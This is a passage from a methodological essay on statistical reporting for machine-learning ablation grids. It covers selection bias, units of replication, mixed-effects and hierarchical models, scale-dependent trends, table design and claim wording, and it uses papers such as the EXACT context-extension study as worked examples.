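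Readers can't see configurations that an author ran but didn't report. Zhu and colleagues give the values of the three main settings in EXACT (the average extra weight, how sharply it favours rarer lengths, and the context length at which it begins) but not how they chose them. If they compared several values on NoLiMa and RULER, the printed gains are somewhat too high. This would hardly matter for a gain of 10 points but could account for much of a gain of 1 point. However, the first two settings are the same for all seven models and the third follows a simple rule based on the training stage, so they can't have tuned each row separately.

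Dividing 0.05 by a result's p-value gives the largest family of comparisons, including any unreported ones, in which the result would still pass Bonferroni. For Qwen2.5-7B, the RULER gain at trained lengths would pass in a family of about 59 comparisons and the one at extrapolated lengths in a family of 12, while the NoLiMa gain at trained lengths would pass only if it were the sole comparison. The smallest Qwen's gains are so many standard errors from zero that no realistic amount of searching over questions could have produced them.

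### Reporting a winner fairly

The easiest remedy is for authors to disclose how many configurations they ran, which data they used to choose the winner, and whether the analysis followed the plan. Saha and colleagues had planned several control requirements, including one that a particular model reach 75% accuracy when given all the physical properties. The results didn't meet these requirements, but they continued and therefore call their whole analysis exploratory. Disclosure lets the reader estimate the bias from a table like the one above, though it doesn't remove it.

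Picking the winner on one half of the questions and reporting its score on the other half removes part of the bias. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (Lee, 2026) uses this design to estimate how many abstracts AI models helped to write. Lee chose words that had become unexpectedly common in half of the journals and measured them in the other half. For years before ChatGPT, when the true answer was zero, the largest rise of any single word was between 0.7 and 6.3 percentage points, while the split-half measure, which combines a set of words, ranged from −0.8 to +2.9. The two measures differ in other ways as well, but only the split-half measure ever came out below zero, which suggests that splitting reduced the upward bias. Questions that share a passage should stay in the same half, just as Lee kept each journal whole.

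Splitting the questions doesn't correct for a lucky training seed, which raises the model's score on both halves. Suppose seeds and questions each add independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point to each variant's score. The best of 15 equally good variants will score about 2.5 points too high on average. Choosing on half of the questions and reporting on the other half still leaves an average bias of about 1 point, all of it from the seed. Retraining the winner with a new seed and testing it on the same questions leaves about 1.2 points, all of it from the questions. Removing the bias entirely requires both a new seed and new questions.

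This is why a fresh confirmation run is the strongest remedy. It takes less work than it seems, because the author only has to retrain the winner and the baseline with a new shared seed and test both on questions that played no part in the choice. Yamaguchi and colleagues did part of this when they ran extra seeds for their best data mixture, but they used the same test questions. The table should give the confirmation result as the estimate of the gain and label the original score as the one that led to the choice. Averaging the two would bring back part of the bias.

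## Making claims that span model sizes, context lengths and tasks

Corrections for multiple comparisons determine which individual rows an author may highlight. Abstracts usually make the broader claim that a method works across models, context lengths and tasks. The strength of that claim depends on how many independent results the grid contains.

### What 28 out of 28 supports

Zhu and colleagues report that EXACT improves results in all 28 comparisons. If the weighting had no effect and each row were an independent coin toss, the chance that all 28 would favour the same variant would be 2/2²⁸, or less than one in a hundred million.

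That number is meaningless here because the rows are far from independent. They share trained models, they use the same two benchmarks and the same instruction data for fine-tuning, and the whole grid uses only three mixtures of pretraining text.

The unit of replication in an experiment is what researchers would have to redo to get a result that could contradict the claim. For a claim about a training method, that means training another pair of models. We learn more about an existing pair by testing it at another context length, but we learn nothing about how the next pair would turn out.

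The table shows the two-sided sign-test p-value when every unit favours EXACT, for different choices of unit:

| Unit | Number in the grid | p-value | Claim that needs this unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row | 28 | 0.000000007 | None, since rows share models |
| Pair of trained models | 7 | 0.016 | EXACT helps models like these |
| Training window and text mixture | 3 | 0.25 | EXACT helps with other windows and texts |
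| Model family | 2 | 0.5 | EXACT helps other families |
| Benchmark | 2 | 0.5 | EXACT improves long-context ability in general |

The p-value of 0.016 is decent evidence that the method works on models of this kind. The broader claims may also be true, but two families and two benchmarks are too few to support them statistically, so readers have to judge them by how plausible the mechanism is. Even for models of this kind, seven successes out of seven don't rule out failures. If EXACT helped only 65% of such models, it would still succeed on all seven about 5% of the time.

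In the benchmark of Akhtar and colleagues, Muon beat AdamW in all 20 comparisons. This streak is shorter but provides more evidence, because each comparison used a separate pair of training runs. It is strong evidence about the four settings tested (two language models and two image classifiers). For a claim about a fifth setting, each tested setting counts only once, so the result is four wins out of four, with a p-value of 0.125.

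Treating repeated runs of the same task as independent also makes intervals too narrow. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) analyses 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The average success rate is 0.4825 whether one averages all 400 results directly or averages within each task first. But the standard error is 0.025 if all 400 results are treated as independent, and 0.073 if only the 20 tasks are.

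The EXACT grid shows a similar pattern. Its average gain is 4.8 points, with a 95% interval of +3.1 to +6.6 if we treat the rows as independent. Averaging the four gains of each model first gives seven values, from 1.1 for Qwen2.5-7B to 12.8 for LLaMA-3.2-3B. The t interval over those seven values is wider, from +1.0 to +8.6.

### Ways to summarise the grid

Common summaries answer different questions, so an author can choose one by deciding what the claim is about:

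| Summary | Question it answers | Result for EXACT's main grid |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-average | How large is the average gain over these rows? | +4.8 points |
| Win count | How often does the variant score higher? | 28 of 28 rows, 7 of 7 models |
| Average rank | Which variant usually ranks ahead? | 1.0 for EXACT, 2.0 for standard CPT |
| Mixed-effects model | How large is the average gain over models like these? | +4.8 (+1.0 to +8.6) |
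| Bayesian hierarchical model | What gain should we expect on the next model or task? | Roughly −6 to +16 for an eighth model |

The **macro-average** is the easiest summary to understand, but a few rows can dominate it. LLaMA-3.2-3B accounts for a seventh of the rows and 38% of the total gain. Without that model, the average falls from 4.8 to 3.5 points. The median of all 28 gains is 2.9.

A **win count** gives the smallest gain (+0.83) the same weight as the largest (+17.91), but it is useful when tasks are scored on scales that can't sensibly be averaged.

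**Average rank.** Ranks extend the win count to more than two variants. The Friedman test, which Williams describes, checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would produce:

χ² = 12N / (k(k+1)) × (ΣR² − k(k+1)²/4)

N is the number of tasks, k is the number of methods, and the sum runs over the methods' average ranks R. Williams's example compares a graph neural network with a large language model at identifying naturally occurring sentences that mix two languages. The graph neural network is more accurate on 4 of 11 language pairs and the language model on the other 7. Their average ranks are 1.64 and 1.36, which gives χ² = 0.82 and a p-value of 0.37. With two methods, the test uses only these win counts, so the size of the accuracy differences doesn't affect the result.

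In the EXACT weighting ablation, the six variants rank in the same order on all four average scores. The Friedman test gives χ² = 20 and a p-value of about 0.001, but this is weaker support for the whole ordering than it looks, because the four scores come from the same six trained models and aren't independent rankings. Ranking also treats EXACT's 0.12-point lead over its normalized version and the 3-point gap between the packed-position weighting and the uniform boost as equal one-step differences.

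**Mixed-effects model.** This model estimates several sources of variation at once. In the basic version that Williams gives, the score of method i on task j is

score = μ + α_i + β_j + noise

where μ is the overall average, α_i is the fixed effect of the method and β_j is a random effect that makes some tasks harder than others. An ablation grid needs more terms:

score = μ + method + model + (method × model) + question + noise

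Here the method is a fixed effect and the other terms are random. The method × model term lets the gain differ between models. Without it, the analysis treats the true gain as the same for every model, and the interval is usually too narrow for a claim about new models. The plain model term can't replace it, because it only accounts for some models scoring higher overall, and that difference cancels when we compare two variants of one model.

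In a balanced grid of gains like EXACT's, a simple mixed model with one random effect per model gives the same interval as averaging each model's four gains. It also estimates that the gains have a standard deviation of about 3.9 points between models and 2.7 points between the rows of one model, so we would learn more about the average gain by testing another model than by adding another row for an existing one.

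Two recent papers define their random effects carefully. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), a study of how grammatical generalizations transfer between languages, compares 24 training conditions with three seeds each. It models the probability of a particular response as

logit(p) = μ_c + a_i + b_r

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1−p), μ_c is the average for the condition, a_i the effect of the test item and b_r the effect of the training run. The b_r term means that the uncertainty about a condition reflects how much independently trained models differ, however many test items each one answers. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) compares search systems built on language models. It treats the systems as fixed and the datasets and queries as random, because the aim is to estimate each system's performance over datasets in general.

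A mixed model can't separate sources of variation that the experiment's design doesn't distinguish. *DEPART* (2026) covers 7 models, about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages with one observation per combination, so it leaves out the three-way interaction, which can't be separated from noise. EXACT has one pair of training runs per model, so the 3.9 points of variation between models include variation from the random seed.

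Papers also often leave out variation between benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a statistical model to nearly 30,000 outcomes from 54 models on nine benchmarks. It includes a separate term for how much each model's performance depends on the benchmark, because this dependence can change the ranking even when average abilities stay the same. Adding questions from one benchmark can't reveal the dependence, and an estimate from only two benchmarks, as in the EXACT grid, would be nearly useless.

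**Bayesian hierarchical model.** Williams recommends this model for comparing two methods across tasks. For task i, it describes the difference in score on question j in two layers:

difference_ij ~ Normal(Δ_i, σ_i²)

Δ_i ~ t(Δ₀, σ₀)

Each task has its own true gain Δ_i and its own noise σ_i. The true gains come from a t distribution, which is bell-shaped with somewhat heavy tails. Its centre Δ₀ is the average gain over tasks of this kind, and its scale σ₀ describes how much the tasks differ. The predicted gain on the next task is a new draw from this distribution.

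In the mixed-language example, Williams uses a version for right-or-wrong answers. For the next language pair, it gives a 74% chance that the two methods are practically equivalent, a 21% chance that the language model is better and a 5% chance that the graph network is better. None of these reaches 95%, so the comparison is undecided, but the three probabilities are much more informative than the Friedman test's 0.37.

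The prediction for a new model is always less certain than the estimate of the average, because the new model's own gain can deviate from that average. For EXACT, assuming normally distributed gains, the interval for the average is +1.0 to +8.6 points, but the interval for an eighth model is about −6 to +16. The negative end is partly due to the normal assumption, since the seven averages are all positive and skewed by one large value. Without that assumption, if the eighth model comes from the same population as the other seven, there is a 1 in 8 chance that its gain is the smallest of the eight, and so below 1.1 points.

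A hierarchical model with prior information about the tasks can also reduce the noise from small ones, though the improvement depends on how good that information is. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example with three tasks, one of which has few questions. A bootstrap interval for the average difference in accuracy runs from −0.059 to +0.0097, so it includes zero and misses a real difference, while the hierarchical model reduces the noise from the small task. The bootstrap interval is less wrong than the paper suggests, since it only leaves the comparison undecided.

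Williams points out that the hierarchical model needs gains that are comparable across tasks. That is doubtful for gains measured in raw percentage points in the EXACT grid, where baselines range from 3.6% on NoLiMa to 87.6% on RULER.

### When a gain is significant at one length only

Suppose a method gains 2.0 points at 64K with a standard error of 0.8, and 0.6 points at 4K with a standard error of 0.6. The first gain is significant (p = 0.01) and the second is not (p = 0.32). These two results don't establish that the method helps at long lengths but not at short ones, or that its benefit grows with length, because neither test compares the two gains.

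Both claims are about the difference between the gains, which is 1.4 points. If the two estimates are independent, its standard error is √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1.0. The 95% interval runs from −0.6 to +3.4 and the p-value is 0.16, so the data are compatible with the same gain at both lengths. Gelman and Stern (2006) warn about this error in *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*.

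Even a much larger gap between p-values can mean little. The blog post *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) explains that p-values of 0.2 and 0.005 correspond to estimates 1.3 and 2.8 standard errors from zero. If the estimates come from two identical experiments, they differ by only about 1.1 standard errors of the difference.

In a grid, the estimates at two context lengths often share questions, which can make the difference between them more precise. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two gains in the example, the standard error of the difference falls from 1.0 to 0.72 and the p-value falls to 0.05. A bootstrap over whole questions accounts for this correlation if each resample recomputes the difference between the gains.

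With more than two lengths, it is better to test for a trend than to compare the two ends. Doublings are a natural scale for context length, so let x be the base-2 logarithm of the length in thousands of tokens. Then fit a straight line to the gains:

slope = Σ(x − x̄) × gain / Σ(x − x̄)²

Suppose the gains at 4K, 8K, 16K, 32K and 64K are 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.7 and 2.0, with standard errors of 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. The slope is 0.36 points per doubling. If the gains are independent, its standard error is 0.22 and the p-value is 0.10. This is slightly stronger evidence than comparing only 4K and 64K, because the slope also uses the middle lengths, but it is still not clear evidence of a trend. The same bootstrap works here, with the slope recomputed in each resample. A claim about a trend across models should treat each model's slope as one data point.

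A mixed model can do the same test in one step. Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, use this form to ask whether a system's advantage depends on a property of the text, such as its readability:

score = β + β_d × d + (β_c + β_cd × d) × I + b_s + noise

I is 1 for the new method and 0 for the baseline, d is the property, and b_s is a random effect for each test item. If d is the base-2 logarithm of context length, β_cd is the change in the gain per doubling. Hagmann and colleagues use a likelihood-ratio test to measure how much better this model fits than one without β_c and β_cd. A significant result shows that the method makes some difference, but not that the difference depends on d. A test of the trend alone should compare the full model with one that drops only β_cd.

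The same approach works for model size. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) tests whether the effect of the distance between two languages changes with model size by refitting its statistical model without the interaction between distance and size. To get the fit to converge, the paper dropped the terms that would have let the effect of distance vary between individual language models. With only random intercepts, the test can be too optimistic if the effect does vary.

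### How the scale changes the story

Zhu and colleagues' claim that the gain grows with length rests on relative gains. For the smallest Qwen model on NoLiMa, two further measures give different answers again:

| Measure of the gain | Trained lengths (9.04% → 19.13%) | Extrapolated lengths (3.62% → 8.96%) |
|---|---|---|
| Points | +10.1 | +5.3 |
| Relative to the baseline score | +112% | +148% |
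| Share of errors removed | 11% | 6% |
| Ratio of the odds of a correct answer | 2.4 | 2.6 |

It is correct to say that the gain halves in percentage points, grows by a third relative to the baseline, and barely changes in odds.

The whole grid shows the same disagreement. Among the 14 combinations of model and benchmark, the gain is larger at extrapolated than at trained lengths in 6 when measured in points, 9 when measured relative to the baseline and 6 when measured in odds. These are the averages over the seven models:

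| Benchmark | Points, trained | Points, extrapolated | Relative, trained | Relative, extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoLiMa | +5.9 | +4.0 | +39% | +58% |
| RULER | +5.2 | +4.3 | +9% | +8% |

Only the relative gain on NoLiMa supports the claim, and that average depends heavily on two weak baselines. Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B score under 4% with standard CPT at extrapolated lengths, and their relative gains of 148% and 96% make up 60% of the sum of relative gains across models. Dividing the average absolute gain by the average baseline instead gives 45%, compared with 29% at trained lengths.

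When each model counts as one observation, the trend is uncertain whether the gain is measured in points or as a ratio. From trained to extrapolated lengths, EXACT's gain over the baseline on NoLiMa changes by an average of −1.9 points, with a 95% interval over the seven models of −4.3 to +0.6. The ratio of EXACT's score to the baseline's grows by a factor of 1.13, with an interval of 0.92 to 1.39.

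The paper's chart of relative gains at each length makes the pattern look more consistent than this because it scales the colours separately for each model. Every row therefore has a darkest cell, even if all of that model's gains are small. The chart shows where each model gains most, but not whether the differences are large.

Zhu and colleagues have better support for length selectivity from a separate experiment on LLaMA-3.1-8B. They gave the models questions with and without the relevant evidence in the text and measured how much the evidence shifted each model towards the correct answer. EXACT hardly changed this shift when the evidence was close to the question, but increased it when the evidence was 4K to 64K tokens away. The experiment varies distance directly and doesn't divide by a small baseline, but it covers only one pair of models, and the reported increases have no intervals.

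Percentage points are usually the best default scale because they show how many more questions the model answers correctly. Relative gains can be reasonable when the baseline is well above zero and precisely measured. Odds are useful when some scores are near 0 or 100%, where there is little room to move in points. When the direction of a trend depends on the scale, the claim needs to include the scale, as in "the relative gain on NoLiMa is larger at extrapolated lengths", and the table should include the baseline scores so that readers can calculate the gains on other scales.

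### Model sizes outside the grid

A trend in model size matters most to readers who want to use a method on a model larger than any in the table. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, for example, Muon's speedup over AdamW shrank as models grew, falling to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

The practical benefit had vanished at 1.2 billion parameters. After training on 193 billion tokens, models of that size averaged 66.98 over ten benchmarks with Muon and 67.15 with AdamW. Someone who had tested Muon only on the smallest models would have expected a much better result. Wen and colleagues also fitted curves to 16 runs and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

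Later results don't fit that prediction well. Muon kept its advantage in the much larger models of Khona and colleagues. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) trained models that generate images or video and found a lower validation loss with Muon at all four sizes, from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters, although AdamW reached intermediate loss levels in less training time. The setups differ too much to show exactly why the prediction failed, but extrapolating a shrinking gain can be as risky as assuming a constant one.

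Tuning can reverse a size trend. In Xin's study of scaled weight decay, the method's advantage at the shared setting shrank from 0.035 to 0.024 bits per byte as the models grew from 1.9 to 15 million active parameters. With both methods tuned, the advantage grew from 0.0036 to 0.0051 over the same sizes. The untuned results alone would have suggested that the method matters less on larger models, whereas the tuned results suggest that it matters more. Xin declines to extrapolate beyond the largest size, which is sensible because the trend rests on three points.

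Authors also tend to change other settings along with model size. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the average gain from their synthetic warm-up fell from 1.3 points at 3 billion parameters to 0.6 at 7 billion, though it stayed positive throughout training. But the larger model trained on about 11 tokens per parameter, compared with 33 for the smaller one, and at a lower learning rate. They suggest that the shorter training may explain part of the drop, but we can't determine how much from this experiment.

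Gains in the EXACT grid don't follow a clear trend with model size that could be extrapolated. From smallest to largest, the four Qwen models gain an average of 7.9, 2.1, 2.9 and 1.1 points, and the three LLaMA models gain 2.9, 12.8 and 4.1. The cleanest comparison is between Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, which have the same nominal size, training window and text mixture. Their gains of 2.9 and 12.8 points differ by more than those of any two Qwen models. The LLaMA model had more room to improve because its baseline on RULER at trained lengths was much lower (58.0%, compared with 80.5%). The seed may also have contributed, since each model had only one training pair.

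The data therefore support a claim about models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters from these two families. To extend the claim to 70-billion-parameter models, an author would need at least one pair of runs much closer to that size, with the same training window and text mixture as a smaller model in the grid, so that only size changes.

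## Laying out the table and wording the claims

How strong a claim a grid can support depends on facts that readers can't recover from the scores, such as the number of training runs behind each cell. Authors have to report these facts, preferably in the main text. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, lets reviewers decide whether to open an appendix, and NeurIPS tells authors to treat it as optional reading. The EXACT intervals are in an appendix, and the main table of Zhu and colleagues uses the same arrow beside +0.83 and +17.91.

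### What a reader has to be able to find

| Item | In the EXACT paper |
|---|---|
| Questions per task, and clusters if questions share a source | 500 examples for each RULER task; no count for NoLiMa; no clusters |
| Training seeds per cell | Missing |
| What the interval covers | Test examples |
| Interval method and level | Paired bootstrap, 95%; no bootstrap variant or number of resamples |
| Resampling unit | Examples within each evaluation cell (explicit only for the weighting ablation) |
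| Number of comparisons | 28 rows that a reader can count; no number of settings tried |
| Paired difference from the baseline, with its interval | Yes, in the appendix |

This is a better record than most papers have, and a few sentences would fill the gaps. If Zhu and colleagues trained each variant once and resampled whole questions, their caption could read:

> Scores are percentages. Brackets show paired 95% percentile-bootstrap intervals for the gain over standard CPT. We resampled questions 9,999 times, keeping each question's results at all context lengths together. We trained each variant once, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs. They are pointwise, with no adjustment for the table's 28 comparisons.

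Incomplete error-bar labels are common. Arawjo quotes one from Anthropic, "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", which gives the method but doesn't specify whether the bar is a standard error or an interval.

A ± that is fully explained in a table can appear without its explanation in the paper's summary. *Reconstruction* (Chen, Fei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can work out a paper's main idea from its reference list, with other models judging the answers. In its main table, the ± in each subject column is the standard deviation across judges, while in the average column it is the standard deviation across six subjects. The caption explains both, but the paper's list of contributions gives the best single model's average as 13.3% ± 2.3% with no label, and many readers will take the ± 2.3% for the uncertainty of the score.

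Chen and colleagues also state in the text that the ± values "describe dispersion across judges", and they compute a separate interval by resampling papers. In astronomy, their multi-agent system scores 36.5 ± 11.4 across judges, with a 95% interval over papers of 30.5 to 44.2. Testing more papers would narrow the interval but would not reduce the disagreement between judges. Two of their other practices are worth copying. They put the number of papers in each column heading (120 for machine learning, 78 for medicine), and they include a table that accounts for every step from 879 collected titles to the 643 papers they scored.

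Rounding matters a little too. Zhu and colleagues print two decimal places, although most of their gains have standard errors between 0.3 and 0.9 points. Rounded to one decimal, the two NoLiMa intervals for Qwen2.5-7B both have a lower bound of 0.0, which is fairer than showing −0.02 and +0.03. The unrounded numbers can go in a data file for anyone who wants to recompute results.

### A bare table and a full one

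Miller illustrates the difference with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. This is the usual kind of table:

| Benchmark | Galleon | Dreadnought | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 65.5 | 63.0 | +2.5 |
| HumanEval | 83.6 | 86.7 | −3.1 |
| MGSM | 75.3 | 78.0 | −2.7 |

Dreadnought appears to win two of the three benchmarks, and by wider margins. Miller then suggests several additions, combined here into one table, with standard errors in brackets:

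| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Galleon | Dreadnought | Paired difference | 95% interval | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | – | 65.5 (0.7) | 63.0 (0.7) | +2.5 (0.7) | +1.2 to +3.8 | 0.50 |
| HumanEval | 164 | – | 83.6 (3.2) | 86.7 (3.0) | −3.1 (2.1) | −7.2 to +1.0 | 0.64 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 75.3 (1.6) | 78.0 (1.5) | −2.7 (1.7) | −6.1 to +0.7 | 0.37 |

Galleon is clearly better at MATH. The other two comparisons are undecided, though both estimates favour Dreadnought. Miller suggests that a careful analyst would therefore tend towards the opposite conclusion from the bare table, but this slightly overstates the evidence.

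The clustering adjustment changes one of the results. If translations of the same question were treated as independent, the MGSM standard error would be 0.9 for each model, and Dreadnought's lead of 2.7 points would be significant even in an unpaired comparison.

Partly redundant columns also let readers catch mistakes. On HumanEval, standard errors of 3.2 and 3.0 with a correlation of 0.64 imply a paired standard error of about 2.6, but Miller reports 2.1. The discrepancy doesn't matter here, since the numbers are fictional and the difference isn't significant either way, but a reviewer could ask about it if the results were real.

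A grid with 28 rows may not have room for every column of the full table. The columns to keep are the baseline score, the paired gain and its interval. Question and cluster counts can move to the column headings or to one line per benchmark, and the variant's own score can be left out, since it is the baseline plus the gain.

### Plots, arrows and bold type

For more than about a dozen rows, a plot of the gains is usually easier to read than a table. It needs one point per row with a horizontal line for its interval, a vertical line at zero and, if there is an equivalence margin, a shaded band around zero. Such a plot of the EXACT grid, grouped by model, would show clearly that all four gains on LLaMA-3.2-3B are far from zero and that ten of the 28 gains are below 2 points. If there are only a few seeds, the plot can show each seed's gain as a dot.

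A bar chart of the scores would hide most of this. On RULER at trained lengths, Qwen2.5-7B's bars would reach 87.6 and 88.7, and the gain would be hard to see. Arawjo describes two further problems with bars, citing experiments by Correll and Gleicher. Viewers treat values inside the bar as likelier than values just above it, and they read the end of an error bar as a sharp cutoff between possible and impossible values. Arawjo proposes a "smudge plot", which shows the 95% interval in solid colour that fades out towards the ends of the 99% and 99.9% intervals. The design is sensible, but plotting the differences instead of the scores probably matters more.

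Tables remain better for small comparisons and for readers who want to reuse the numbers, for example to apply a Holm correction to printed interval bounds, which is hard to do from a figure. For a large grid, the best arrangement is a plot in the main text and the full table in the appendix.

Readers may compare two gains in a plot by checking whether their intervals overlap, which can be misleading. To support a claim that one gain is larger than another, the author should plot the difference between them as its own row.

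Bold type can mislead even when the caption defines it. Chen and colleagues bold the highest score in each column. In their machine-learning column, that is Claude Opus 4.8 with 8.2%, ahead of Kimi K3 with 7.9%. Lower in the same table, they score the four best models using only one another as judges, and Kimi K3 leads by 9.3% to 8.8%. The "best" model depends on which models are judging, and the gap is small next to the uncertainty from the choice of papers (7.3% to 11.3% for the 9.3% score). Authors can either bold every row that is statistically tied with the best or leave bold out.

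### Wording that fits the evidence

The first four wordings in this scale make progressively wider claims, roughly following the distinctions Williams draws between trained models, training methods and tasks.

| Wording | Minimum evidence | Where EXACT stands |
|---|---|---|
| "A scored higher than B in this run" | Both scores on the same questions, with the number of runs | All 28 rows |
| "This trained A is better than this trained B on questions of this kind" | A paired interval over questions, or clusters, that excludes zero, with a correction if the author picked the row | 26 rows, or about 24 after a Holm correction |
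| "Training with A gives better results than training with B" | Several paired seeds and an interval that includes seed variation; at least six pairs for a sign-flip test | Not measured for any single model |
| "A is better across models and tasks" | An interval that treats each model, or each task, as one observation | Supported for models like the seven tested; not for tasks, with only two benchmarks |
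| "A and B are equivalent within ±δ" | A margin with an outside justification, fixed in advance, and a 90% interval inside it | Not tested |

A paper can have enough evidence for a broad claim but not for a narrower one. The seven EXACT pairs support a claim about the average gain over similar models, but without repeated seeds they can't show how much the gain on any single model would change after retraining.

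An equivalence claim also has to name whether it concerns two trained models or two training methods.

Verb tense changes a claim more than authors tend to notice. "EXACT improved NoLiMa scores" reports an experiment, while "EXACT improves NoLiMa scores" is a prediction about the next one. Machine-learning abstracts almost always use the present tense, often for results from one training run. The word "consistent" can also mislead. Zhu and colleagues use it for gains that agree in direction but range from 0.8 to 17.9 points, and a reader could easily think the sizes agree too.

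### Three sentences from the EXACT paper

The abstract states that "EXACT improves all twenty-eight trained/extrapolated NoLiMa and RULER comparisons" in the main table. If each variant had one run, this version would keep everything the data support:

> EXACT scored higher than standard CPT in all 28 NoLiMa and RULER comparisons, which used one pair of training runs for each of seven Qwen and LLaMA models. The gains ranged from 0.8 to 17.9 points and averaged 4.8 points (95% interval over the seven models: 1.0 to 8.6). In 26 of the 28 comparisons, the paired 95% interval over test questions excludes zero.

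The first sentence is more cautious than the original. The second is also carefully worded, but it claims more than anything in the abstract because it estimates how much the method helps on average.

The next sentence to change is "Standard QA and reasoning are preserved, with a +0.24 macro change". Without an interval for this change, the paper's figures support only:

> On three of the seven models, the average score over six ordinary question-answering benchmarks rose by 0.24 points, and the largest drop on any one benchmark was 0.21 points.

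If Zhu and colleagues' question-level data confirm the rough interval of −0.3 to +0.8, they could add that the data rule out an average loss of more than about 0.3 points in these trained models. This is close to what they meant by "preserved."

In the conclusion, the paper reports from its evidence probe that "distant evidence is more strongly converted into answer likelihood in the long-distance regime". The sentence follows a summary of results on seven models, and neither the abstract nor the conclusion mentions that the probe used only one pair. A version with the scope restored:

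> In one pair of LLaMA-3.1-8B models, evidence 4K to 64K tokens from the question moved the EXACT model further towards the correct answer than it moved the standard model on both probe tasks. The differences were 0.177 and 0.311 in answer margin, and 2.2 and 3.2 points at the answer level. At short distances the two models were nearly the same.

The only limitation their conclusion mentions is that they didn't test pretraining from scratch. A second sentence could add that the intervals leave out variation between training seeds and that model size, window length and text mixture change together across the grid.

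### Limits in one sentence

Several 2026 papers state their limitations in a few words. Saha and colleagues, for example, label their intervals as pointwise. After testing one model family at 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, they write, "The three Qwen sizes do not establish a scaling law." They present a table of example failures "without estimating their frequency", and they do not infer the missing scores for a model tested under only some of the conditions. This last precaution applies to any grid with empty cells, because an average over the filled cells may compare variants on different tasks.

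Chen and colleagues call their multi-agent system's 2.4-fold improvement over a single model an "observed association" for the whole pipeline. The system chooses five ideas from 20 candidates, while the single model submits all five of its own, so part of the improvement may come from having more candidates to choose from. They also disclose that they picked the system's four models by their scores on the same papers. In the abstract, however, they write that review and selection "raises" the match rate, which implies causation. A limit is most useful in the same sentence as the claim, because many people read nothing else.

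### What conferences require and what papers do

NeurIPS has the most explicit rules. Its 2026 template includes a checklist, and the organisers reject papers without one before review. For each item, authors answer yes, no or not applicable and give a justification of one or two sentences, which reviewers see and which appears with the published paper. Besides the item on error bars, three others bear on ablation grids:

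- **Limitations.** Authors should reflect on the scope of their claims, for example if they tested on a few datasets or with a few runs. The organisers instruct reviewers not to penalise honesty here.
- **Experimental details.** Authors should give the hyperparameters and how they chose them.
- **Compute.** Authors should disclose whether the whole project used more compute than the reported experiments, including failed or preliminary runs. This is the nearest the checklist comes to asking how many configurations never reached the table.

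A "no" is acceptable with a good reason and generally isn't grounds for rejection.

Recht (2025), in *Standard error of what now*, traces the error-bar item to 2021, when it was a single question about whether authors had reported error bars, for example over random seeds. He thinks the question was reasonable because some results are stable across seeds and others vary wildly. From 2023 the organisers widened it to include other information about statistical significance. He regards the growing set of rules as statistics creep that could stifle a successful research culture.

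The widening did have a drawback that supports part of his complaint. The 2021 wording referred to training runs, but an author can now answer yes based on a bootstrap over test questions, as Zhu and colleagues could for their main results, without mentioning seeds. However, the current guidelines also call for authors to state which factors the error bars capture. It seems better to keep that instruction and restore the explicit question about seeds than to drop the item.

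ICML asks for much less. Its 2026 review form includes questions on whether claims are well supported and experiments well designed, but none on error bars, seeds or statistical tests. Its author instructions don't mention these either, though they encourage authors to provide code. ICML gave more specific advice in its 2022 *Paper Writing Best Practices*, which told authors to give the number of runs, justify their measure of variation, and state how many values they tried for each hyperparameter. AISTATS, a conference on machine learning and statistics, requires a reproducibility checklist after the references in the final versions of its 2026 papers.

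Evidence on what papers do is limited. Arawjo cites a count in which only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test, with an interval of about 13% to 19% if those papers are treated as a sample. Williams reports that one of the five papers he reviewed for a recent leading conference compared models satisfactorily, which is anecdotal (the exact 95% interval runs from about 1% to 72%) but consistent with that count. Chandrahas cites a 2018 survey by Dror and co-authors of papers in two computational-linguistics venues, which found that authors routinely ignored or misapplied significance tests. He also cites a 2020 study by Card and co-authors, which found many standard test sets too small to reliably detect the effects that papers claim. None of this evidence is about ablation grids, where the number of comparisons makes the problem worse.

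### The cost of repeated runs

Authors often say they can't afford to train everything several times. This is true for the largest models, and the NeurIPS template gives the expense of error bars as an example of a proper justification for answering no on its checklist.

For many published grids, though, running a second seed takes less compute than it sounds. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. By that rule, all the continued pretraining in the EXACT grid, for both variants of all seven models, takes about 4 × 10²⁰ operations. Zhu and colleagues used eight H100 processors, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At a fifth of peak speed, this pretraining would take about three days. Fine-tuning and evaluation would add to that, but a second seed for every cell looks feasible, and one for the smallest model would take about half an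 hour of pretraining.

Much of the uncertainty can also be estimated without any training. Chandrahas's evalci computes paired intervals, cluster adjustments and corrections on a laptop, using answers the authors already have. Chen and colleagues reused their existing judgments to estimate how much of their result could come from picking the best of 20 candidates.

If authors release question-by-question results, others can run paired tests. Chandrahas had only overall accuracies for the nine models on the leaderboard and so had to use a less sensitive unpaired test.

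When a second run isn't feasible, the author can still limit the claim to what one run supports, such as "scored higher in one run of each variant." Readers who need more evidence can then decide whether to run the replication.

### Questions for a reviewer

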